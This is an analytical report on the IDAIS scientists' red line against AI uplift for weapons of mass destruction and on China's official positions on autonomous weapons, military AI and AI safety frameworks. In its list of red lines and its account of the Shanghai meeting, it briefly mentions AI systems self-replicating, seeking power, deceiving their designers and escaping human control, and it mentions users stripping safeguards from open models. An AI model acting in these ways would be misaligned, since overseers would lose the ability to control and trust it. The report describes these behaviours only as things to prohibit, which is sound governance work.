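# Chinese Scientists' Red Line on AI and Weapons of Mass Destruction, and China's Official Positions on Military AI

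## Three ways AI bears on weapons, and who speaks for China on each

Leading Chinese AI scientists have joined foreign colleagues in signing statements that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They did so mainly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. The scientists call this prohibition a red line, a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show, whatever the benefits.

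China's government would ban a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It has endorsed some international declarations on responsible military AI and declined to endorse others. It isn't obvious how these positions fit with the scientists' rule, because AI can bear on weapons in quite different ways.

### Uplift, autonomy and command

AI can contribute to a weapon without being part of one. For example, a chatbot might help someone with a little chemistry training get past a step in making a nerve agent that they could not work out themselves. This is usually called uplift, meaning the added ability to cause harm that a person or group gains from an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. The same answer can give a novice a great deal of uplift and an expert none, depending on what they already know and what they could have found in a textbook or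 through a search engine.

Autonomy concerns what a weapon does after someone switches it on. For example, a drone might circle over a road, pick out a vehicle that matches a stored profile and strike it without anyone's approval. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), uses the same three verbs. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three functions, since dropping "identify" might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and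 that the extra word could narrow the scope of the talks too much.

In command, AI can inform decisions without making or operating a weapon. A program might combine radar and satellite data to warn a general of incoming missiles, or rank targets for an officer to approve. A human still gives the order, but may have only minutes to decide and little information besides the program's output. This is most dangerous with nuclear weapons, where a further worry is that a state might let AI make the decision itself.

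These uses can overlap. A system that launched nuclear missiles on its own would raise problems of both autonomy and command. But a remedy for one use does not address the others. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse every question about nerve agents does not put drones under human control, and an army's rule that a human must make every decision to fire does not stop a chatbot from answering those questions.

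### The law on each

Three treaties govern the making of WMD, and China belongs to all of them. None mentions AI.

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or to help other states acquire such weapons. Each party must also prevent these activities on its own territory, which is how the ban reaches individuals.
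- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the broadest clause on assistance: a party may never help anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits. It too obliges states to pass criminal laws.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the five nuclear-weapon states that it recognises, China among them, to help other states build the bomb. It does not forbid the five to work on their own warheads, with or without AI.

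No comparable treaty covers radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The three treaties bind governments, so whether a company must stop its model from giving uplift depends on the national laws that implement them.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, governs autonomous weapons. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians. States in the UN talks agree that IHL applies to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for using them, but disagree about whether anything further is needed. Bruun and colleagues see growing support for a two-tier arrangement that would prohibit LAWS that cannot be used in compliance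 with IHL and limit all others. China has made its own distinction between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons since 2022.

The natural place for extra rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes a general framework with five protocols, each on a type of weapon, such as mines or incendiaries. Parties can add more protocols, as they did in 1995 when they banned lasers meant to blind people before any army had used one. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would like to follow that precedent. The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so the nuclear launch system imagined above would fall outside it.

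No treaty deals specifically with AI in command. IHL applies to any attack that follows from a program's advice, but no agreement sets out what such a program may do or how much a commander may rely on it. Talks on the subject have barely begun. When the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states for their views on military AI other than LAWS, 31 replied, compared with 73 that had answered a similar request about LAWS a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have better developed positions on autonomous weapons. In his report of June 2025, Guterres urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that only humans would decide on nuclear use. The General Assembly then scheduled three days of informal exchanges on military AI for June 2026. Outside the UN, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced non-binding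 documents.

Uplift is not on the agenda at those meetings. Bruun and colleagues find "a clear separation" within the UN between military and civilian AI. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are limited to non-military uses. A chatbot that explains nerve agents is a civilian product, so Bruun and colleagues discuss chemical and biological risk under civilian AI, as something for developers and their regulators to assess. A government can therefore state firm views on drones in one forum and say nothing about chatbots in another without contradicting itself.

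### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention, including China. They meet in Geneva and hold a review conference every five years. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has handled the convention's work on LAWS. The *Final report* (2025) of the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties calls the group "open-ended", which in UN usage means that any party may take part. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that states could work on a text without first settling whether it would bind them.

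China does not always fully accept a text that it lets pass by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection, and points out that a state can join a consensus while putting its reservations on record. China and ten other states did this in July 2023 in a UN working group on information security. They let a report pass but complained about its language on human rights and international humanitarian law, and reserved the right to "interpret or reject" provisions that contradicted their national laws and values.

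The consensus rule also lets a single objection block any decision. According to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, the rule is more a tradition of the CCW than an explicit requirement: the delegates in 1980 adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The tradition has still held, and it shaped the outcome of the November 2026 review conference.

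*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the last nights of that conference. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, attributes the last changes to Russia, based on reports from a closed room. The conference president confirmed the change of verb but said only that "some countries" had objected, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The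 parties now have two years to elaborate an instrument, again by consensus, with no commitment to make it binding.

In the First Committee of the General Assembly, in New York, states can and do vote. All UN members sit on the committee, which covers disarmament and international security. The United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)* sets out its yearly routine of a general debate, thematic discussions and action on draft resolutions. The drafts it approves go on to the full Assembly. Ebo and Prizeman count 49 votes on the 63 drafts adopted at the session of late 2025, and another 160 on single paragraphs. No state has a veto, but the resolutions do not bind. At most, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee* explains, they can help to set standards of behaviour and show which governments stand apart. The votes are very useful for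 establishing a country's position, since a state must choose yes, no or abstain, while in Geneva it can keep quiet.

### Who speaks for China

Foreign reports often attribute to "China" what a professor, a diplomat or a military spokesperson has said. They do not carry the same authority.

| Speaker | Usual subject | What a statement commits |
|---|---|---|
| University and laboratory scientists | Uplift; loss of control over advanced AI | The signatories alone |
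| Semi-official associations and think tanks | Risks of advanced AI; military AI in unofficial talks | No one formally, though it may signal what officials would tolerate |
| Foreign ministry, through its arms control department | Autonomous weapons, military AI, the WMD treaties | The state, politically; legally only once China joins a treaty |
| Defence ministry and armed forces | Military policy and practice | Official policy if the ministry speaks; only the author if an officer writes in a journal |
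| Regulators of civilian AI | What companies may develop and offer | Companies in China, where the text is a binding rule |

The scientists have more influence than the table suggests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main channels for policy ideas in the Chinese system who often advise senior leaders. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the main centre for these academics. The paper singles out, among others, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Their influence is hard to measure, and it does not make the statements they sign government policy.

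The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is harder to place. It appeared in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It links universities, state-backed laboratories and research institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible, but could not establish what its relationship with the government is. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also provides services to the military industry, so civilian and military AI are less clearly separated in Beijing than at the UN.

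Fu Ying, one of CnAISDA's leading figures, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Former officials like her are typical participants in Track II dialogue, in which non-officials from different countries discuss matters of state, often with their governments' knowledge. Participants can try out ideas that serving diplomats cannot yet raise, and their governments can disown those ideas afterwards.

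The foreign ministry is usually the best source for the state's own view, because its arms control department handles the position papers and UN negotiations on these subjects. Its wording still needs careful reading. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China's delegate welcomed the GGE's final report and hoped for "a mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations. That statement supports more work in the CCW but doesn't commit China to a treaty.

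A diplomat's promise also cannot direct the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, while the defence ministry mainly deals with foreign militaries and the press. An assurance from the foreign or defence ministry is evidence of official policy, but the commission issues the orders that would put it into practice, and it publishes few of them. Xi leads the party and the state as well as the commission, so a statement he makes himself or agrees on with a foreign president outweighs anything in the table.

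The regulators, mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China and the industry ministry, have the most direct power over uplift because they can tell developers what their models must refuse, but they have no authority over the army's weapons.

The scientists' red line concerns uplift, and the scientists can commit only themselves to it. The state's positions on military AI, which come mostly from diplomats, concern autonomy and, more recently, command. Do the red line and the state's positions agree, conflict, or concern different things?

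## The scientists' red line: no AI help with weapons of mass destruction

The red line dates from March 2024, when about two dozen scientists, executives and policy experts met for two days in Beijing. It was the second IDAIS meeting. At the first, near Oxford in October 2023, the participants had already recommended red lines that would trigger the shutdown of an AI system, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a notice from a research centre at Berkeley. In Beijing they drew up a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

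- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". After an "or", the sentence continues: "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".
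- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The signatories say the list is incomplete and promise to extend it at later meetings. Under their proposal, developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. Governments would register large models and training runs, and a country's access to global markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit.

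### Who signed in Beijing

Thirteen of the signatories work in China or have held office there. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists their posts, some of which have been updated since 2024.

| Signatory | Post |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI, Tsinghua University; dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
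| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua; former president of Baidu |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and director of the Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua |
| Fu Ying | No post listed; former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi | Director of a centre for AI ethics and governance, Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a UN advisory body on AI |
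| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); professor at Peking University |
| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman of BAAI |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of BAAI |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor and head of an alignment laboratory, Peking University |
| Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI |
| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI |
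| Edward Tian (Tian Suning) | Chairman of China Broadband Capital and of AsiaInfo |

Zhipu and ByteDance build large models, so the rule would restrict some of the signatories' own products. Nobody from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which also develop leading Chinese models, appears on the lists for Beijing, Venice or Shanghai.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release names none of these officials and none of them signed, so their reported enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the government would accept.

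### The weapons clause, phrase by phrase

The clause applies to AI systems, not to the people who build or use them. Zeng Yi, Guan and colleagues propose a broader approach in a paper on red lines and existential risk, where they want to constrain both advanced AI and the "related AI actors".

The clause covers a system's effect on what people can do. A chatbot that knows a great deal about pathogens but reliably refuses to discuss them complies, because it doesn't increase anyone's ability. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are stricter in this respect, because they cover what a system can do even if it never does it.

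The signatories did not specify the baseline for "substantially increase". It could be a library, a search engine or the AI models already on the market. If it were existing models, the rule would have no effect, because each new model would add only a little to its predecessors. No single release would ever cross the line, even if ten releases together had made a novice dangerous.

The increase can also be measured either as a ratio or as an absolute difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of arriving at a workable design from one in a million to three in a million, and a specialist's from 10 to 15 percent. The novice's chance triples while the specialist's grows by only half, but the specialist's gain of five percentage points equals the combined gain of 25,000 such novices. A regulator who looks at ratios will therefore worry about novices, but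 estimating the expected number of attacks also requires knowing how many people of each kind would try. The Beijing signatories knew that such measures still had to be worked out, and asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before any system came close to them.

Two years later, the signatories of the London statement did use a baseline. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, contains the English and Chinese texts. The signatories cite controlled studies in which AI systems gave "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. That phrase is very close to the Beijing wording, but the signatories do not say whether any system has crossed the red line. The studies do not settle this either, because writing a protocol is only one step. Still, for the line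 to be far off, "substantial" would have to mean something different in the two texts.

The signatories wrote "actors" without a qualifier such as "non-state", "malicious" or "unauthorised". Taken literally, the word includes governments, armies and university researchers with good intentions.

The Beijing clause uses the verb "design" but does not mention building or deploying weapons. In contrast, the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that AI could help malicious actors to "design, build, and deploy" a dangerous agent. The clause's heading, "Assisting Weapon Development", is broader than its text, and the organisers' press release is broader still, referring to systems that "enable building" such weapons. This wording suggests that the drafters meant to cover more than design.

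The signatories do not define "weapons of mass destruction" either. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025) describes them as "including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons", which leaves open whether radiological weapons count.

The words about the two conventions can be read in two ways. They could mean that no AI system should itself violate a convention, which is odd because a program cannot be a party to a treaty. They could also mean that no system should substantially increase the ability of actors to violate a convention. The second reading makes better sense and covers much of what "design" leaves out, because the conventions also forbid producing and stockpiling these weapons. It also extends the rule to small attacks, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has no minimum quantity and so covers even a poison meant for one victim.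 The clause does not refer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so for nuclear weapons the rule covers only design.

### The argument for the rule

The Beijing signatories offered little argument for this clause in particular. They wrote that misuse and loss of control could be catastrophic, recalled the scientific and governmental cooperation of the Cold War, and went on to the list. The London statement supplies most of the missing steps. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

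1. Weapons of mass destruction can do such severe harm that preventing it is worth giving up some of AI's benefits.
2. AI widens the pool of people who are able to make these weapons.
3. Developers can control this at the model, before the help reaches those people.
4. Rival states share an interest in such control, so they can agree on it.

If all four are true, governments have good reason to ban the uplift jointly.

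#### Severe harm

The worst attacks may be unlikely. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed 14 people, far fewer than it intended. A restriction that slows medical research would also lead to deaths, and those deaths may be more certain than the attacks it prevents. The London signatories answer that AI increases the maximum possible harm, possibly by enabling pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. If so, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. This argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for chemical or radiological ones, whose damage still depends on how much material an attacker can obtain and spread.

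#### A wider pool of capable actors

The London signatories say AI has begun to help with the practical skill needed to make a weapon, as well as with information. The usual objection is that information is not what stops people, because making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot does not directly supply. In two years, by the signatories' account, frontier systems went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. By mid-2025 these systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

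This evidence covers individual steps, but an attack requires all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers, is similarly inconclusive. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could not rule out that their models would help novices, but material barriers may still hold those novices back. The second premise is therefore well supported for individual steps but uncertain for a whole attack. It is also getting stronger, since the London signatories describe AI agents that can coordinate several laboratory tasks.

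#### Control at the model

The London signatories themselves concede much of the case against this premise. They call current safeguards, especially on models with openly released weights, "fragile and routinely bypassed". They propose combining several weak measures. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use and check who the users are. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also withhold it. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. A developer could withhold a model with dangerous biological abilities in the same way.

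The reply is much weaker for open models, because most of these measures stop working once anyone can download the weights. The signatories also want controls that do not depend on the model, such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. That is sensible, but in asking for it they in effect concede that controlling the model is not enough.

#### A shared interest among rivals

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the meetings of Soviet and Western scientists that preceded several Cold War arms treaties, including the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The same history also gives sceptics a reason to doubt that an AI agreement between China and the United States would hold. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Other parties had no means of inspecting the programme.

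One reply is that keeping weapons from terrorists requires less trust than giving up one's own. A government that stops its chatbots from helping terrorists is safer even if its rival does nothing. It is safer still if the rival does the same, because terrorists can use either country's models. The 2026 *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from a Chinese and an American organisation, suggests that common ground of this kind exists. The reply doesn't apply to what the two governments do in their own laboratories.

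The scientists signed a clause denying "actors" in general AI help with weapons of mass destruction, but the premises about a wider pool and a shared interest make a good case only for denying it to people outside government.

### Hard cases

A model that designs vaccines has to predict which changes to a virus matter, and some of that knowledge could help someone make the virus more dangerous. The Beijing wording on design has no exception for good purposes, so a model that substantially increases anyone's ability to design a biological weapon crosses the line, however many lives it might save. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, and research for protection is permitted. The London signatories take a middle course, saying that until broader defences mature, only "validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions"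 should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities. This rule is more workable than the Beijing one, but it could allow what the Beijing wording forbids, because that wording also covers models that increase a vetted virologist's ability to design a weapon.

Read literally, the clause applies even to a nuclear-armed state's own weapons laboratory. If physicists there, Chinese or American, trained a model that substantially helped them design warheads, the clause would forbid it, since they are actors and a warhead is a weapon of mass destruction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would not. The laboratory could argue that the model adds little to its staff's decades of experience, so the answer would again depend on the meaning of "substantially". Enforcement would be harder still, because the Beijing signatories rely on domestic regulators, who would have to inspect one of their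 own government's most secret institutions. The Chinese signatories, several of whom advise the government, probably did not mean to condemn its nuclear laboratories, but the text does condemn any such project that gives substantial help.

An openly released model can cross the line after its release. A developer might publish a model that refuses every dangerous request, and a stranger might remove the refusals a week later. The modified copy increases people's ability to make weapons of mass destruction, and no one can recall it. The Beijing statement requires developers to show that a system will not cross the line, which suggests that they have to consider what users can foreseeably do to it. On that view, developers should test the model with its safeguards removed. The London signatories seem to agree, because they recommend filtering dangerous biological material out of the training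 data of open models, so that a model knows less that could be misused if its safeguards are removed. They admit that this only slows the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Whether the clause covers help with production, as opposed to design, depends on the weapon. A model that guided someone through making a known chemical agent would not help to design anything, but it would increase that person's ability to violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the second half of the clause covers it. The same applies to biological agents. A model that helped a state produce material for a nuclear bomb of known design falls outside both halves. This gap is serious because obtaining the material is generally harder than working out a basic design.

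The clause does not rule out AI help in designing a conventional missile, which is not a weapon of mass destruction. The same holds for a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead, as long as the help concerns only the missile. China's official non-proliferation policy is broader. It opposes the spread of WMD "and their means of delivery", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so AI that helped another country build long-range missiles might violate state policy without crossing the scientists' line.

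### From Venice to London

The third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which deals with how to enforce red lines and does not name any weapons. Each developer would have to satisfy its own country's regulators that none of its models, whether released or still in development, would breach limits like the Beijing ones. Because the rule covers development, a company could not avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

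The Venice signatories also proposed a way to handle vague terms like "substantially". Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only light testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the system is safe, as engineers already do for other safety-critical systems. Independent experts might have to approve the safety case before training or deployment continued. The signatories did not set the thresholds this procedure would need for biological, chemical or nuclear uplift. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng all signed again, as did Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

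The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai shifted attention to AI systems that deceive their makers and escape human control. The organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* describes a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) also calls these behavioural red lines. Concordia is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose head was among the signatories. Neither account mentions weapons. A ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction fits this approach only partly, because a perfectly obedient model can still give that help to its user.

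Notable signatories of the Shanghai statement included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun. The scientists again presented their statement to senior officials.

IDAIS addressed weapons again in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the signatories. They describe cyberattacks as an immediate threat, with biological misuse not far behind. The statement does not cover chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it recommends practical measures instead of repeating the Beijing prohibition. The signatories want leading AI countries, particularly China and the United States, to build their own capacity to test models for biological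 uplift "for both experts and non-experts", and they want authorities to get early access to the most worrying systems. Testing for both groups would help because the word "substantially" in the Beijing prohibition leaves open whether to measure uplift for novices or specialists.

### Do "non-state actors" replace "actors"?

The London signatories describe the danger as "malicious, non-state actors" gaining abilities that only states used to have. A footnote defines these actors differently in English and Chinese. The English definition covers individuals, criminal gangs and any other "non-governmental entities" that are both willing and able to misuse AI. The Chinese version that Tsinghua AIR published defines them as groups or individuals without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and economic gain.

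Both definitions cover a terrorist group, but they differ on some other cases. The English definition can include a private company that develops a pathogen on a government's secret orders, because the company is a non-governmental entity. The Chinese definition excludes the company because it has authorisation. An army officer who steals a pathogen and acts alone lacks authorisation and so meets the Chinese definition, but is hardly a "non-governmental entity" under the English one.

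The London text does not formally narrow the Beijing clause. Its signatories neither amend nor withdraw the earlier text, and they use "non-state actors" to describe a threat, not to limit a prohibition. One recommendation also concerns state conduct: government-funded research on biological defence should avoid advancing offensive capabilities as a by-product.

The London statement is narrower in substance, though. Its signatories treat the state as a protector and worry about capabilities spreading beyond its control. The proposal to let validated users keep access matters more than the footnote, because it would allow some people to receive uplift that is denied to others. Anyone who wanted to apply the red line to a government's weapons laboratory would have to rely on the Beijing wording alone.

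### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 a much larger group took up the idea. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. Signatories from China include Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, as well as BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Zhipu, which signed under its newer name, Z.ai.

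The text these signatories signed mentions "engineered pandemics" among the risks of AI but contains no specific prohibition, so they did not endorse a rule on weapons of mass destruction. The often-quoted ban comes from a list of examples in the organisers' FAQ, which also accompanies the French edition, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The organisers note there that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views and that the campaign endorses no particular red line.

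Their example borrows from the Beijing clause, with three changes. It covers systems that "facilitate" the development of these weapons, even if the help is not substantial. It also replaces "design" with the broader term "development". But it bans only deploying such a system, so a company could still build one if it didn't deploy it.

### What the clause leaves out

A drone that chooses and kills its own targets with ordinary explosives does not cross any of the five Beijing red lines. Nor does a program that ranks people as targets for an air strike, even if it is often wrong. An AI system with authority to launch nuclear missiles would not cross the red line on weapons, because it would not help anyone design a warhead. It would not cross the one on power seeking either, as long as it used only the authority its commanders gave it.

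The signatories' red line on cyberattacks has no exception for armed forces, so a military program that could attack a power grid on its own would cross it. They promised to add to the list of red lines, but neither the Venice nor the London statement includes one on autonomous weapons, targeting or nuclear command.

Others who work on red lines treat these subjects separately. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), on a December 2025 workshop in London, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one domain and lethal autonomous weapons in another. The organisers of the Global Call give separate examples for nuclear launch decisions and for weapons that kill without meaningful human control. These examples are the organisers' own, so Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng did not commit to either by signing the Call.

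## How China's government and AI developers treat the same risk

China's government shares the scientists' concern about weapons of mass destruction but has not adopted their Beijing red line. Since 2024, it has warned in official guidance that AI could help people obtain these weapons, but the guidance has no legal force. The nearest counterpart to the red line is also voluntary for companies. It comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, and it includes a level at which a developer should stop.

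### The official warnings

Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for all countries, in October 2023, five months before the scientists met in Beijing. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk by the industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, stresses the Initiative's call to prevent risks and make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The Initiative also urges states to act together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups, but it does not mention weapons of mass destruction.

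TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the English text as reproduced by a European standards office in China, warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It advises developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. The London signatories recommended much the same for open models and biology a year and a half later.

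Version 2.0, released in September 2025, explains more fully how the harm might occur. According to China Daily, it describes a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Control here refers to who can get the knowledge, not to whether developers can control an AI system. Models learn from broad datasets that may include the basics of such weapons, and some can look up more with retrieval tools. Extremists or terrorists could then use the models to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons, which would undermine existing control regimes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the attention to these weapons part of a significant change in the risks the framework covers.

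The TC260 warning covers more kinds of help than the Beijing clause, but fewer kinds of people. Its word "manufacture" includes producing a nuclear bomb of known design, which the scientists left out, and it lists missiles as well as warheads. But it concerns only extremists and terrorists, so a foreign government's weapons laboratory that used a Chinese model would fall under the Beijing clause and not the TC260 warning. TC260 describes a danger and suggests ways to reduce it, whereas the scientists wrote that no system should ever give such help.

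TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The framework calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and commits to studying agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that those norms still have to be written. It also acknowledges that users can remove the safety mechanisms of open models and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

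Part of version 3.0 closely follows a speech that Xi gave in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, quotes his call for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use". Version 3.0 includes the same four measures. Xi therefore supports the aim of preventing misuse, though he spoke of misuse in general. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged more specific risks, those where AI meets biology.

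### Whom the texts bind

| Text | Legal force | How it sets limits |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | None; principles for states | No threshold |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | None; advice, mainly for companies | The idea of grading AI systems, without risk levels |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | None; advice | Five levels of risk |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | None; regulators may use it as a yardstick | Grades risk by use, level of intelligence and scale |
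| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause, in force since January 2026 | Binding, but without detailed duties for developers | No threshold |
| Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021 | Binding on people and organisations in China | Bans help with biological weapons; no reference to AI |

The frameworks may matter more in practice than their legal status suggests. In a state television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches law in Beijing, said version 3.0 is guidance rather than compulsory law, but also a standard regulators can measure companies against. A developer that ignored it would take a risk. The interviewer added that the new version prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, and called these prohibitions red lines. They restrict what users do with a model, whereas the scientists' red line applies to the model itself, whoever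 uses it.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five levels in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. They depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, so they are not thresholds for uplift either. The third criterion fits weapons badly, because a specialised biology model with 50 users would count as small in scale even though one user might be enough to build a weapon. It makes sense for most other harms, since a biased hiring program does more damage the more employers buy it.

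TC260 released similar guidance in May 2026, the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document". Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily's coverage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

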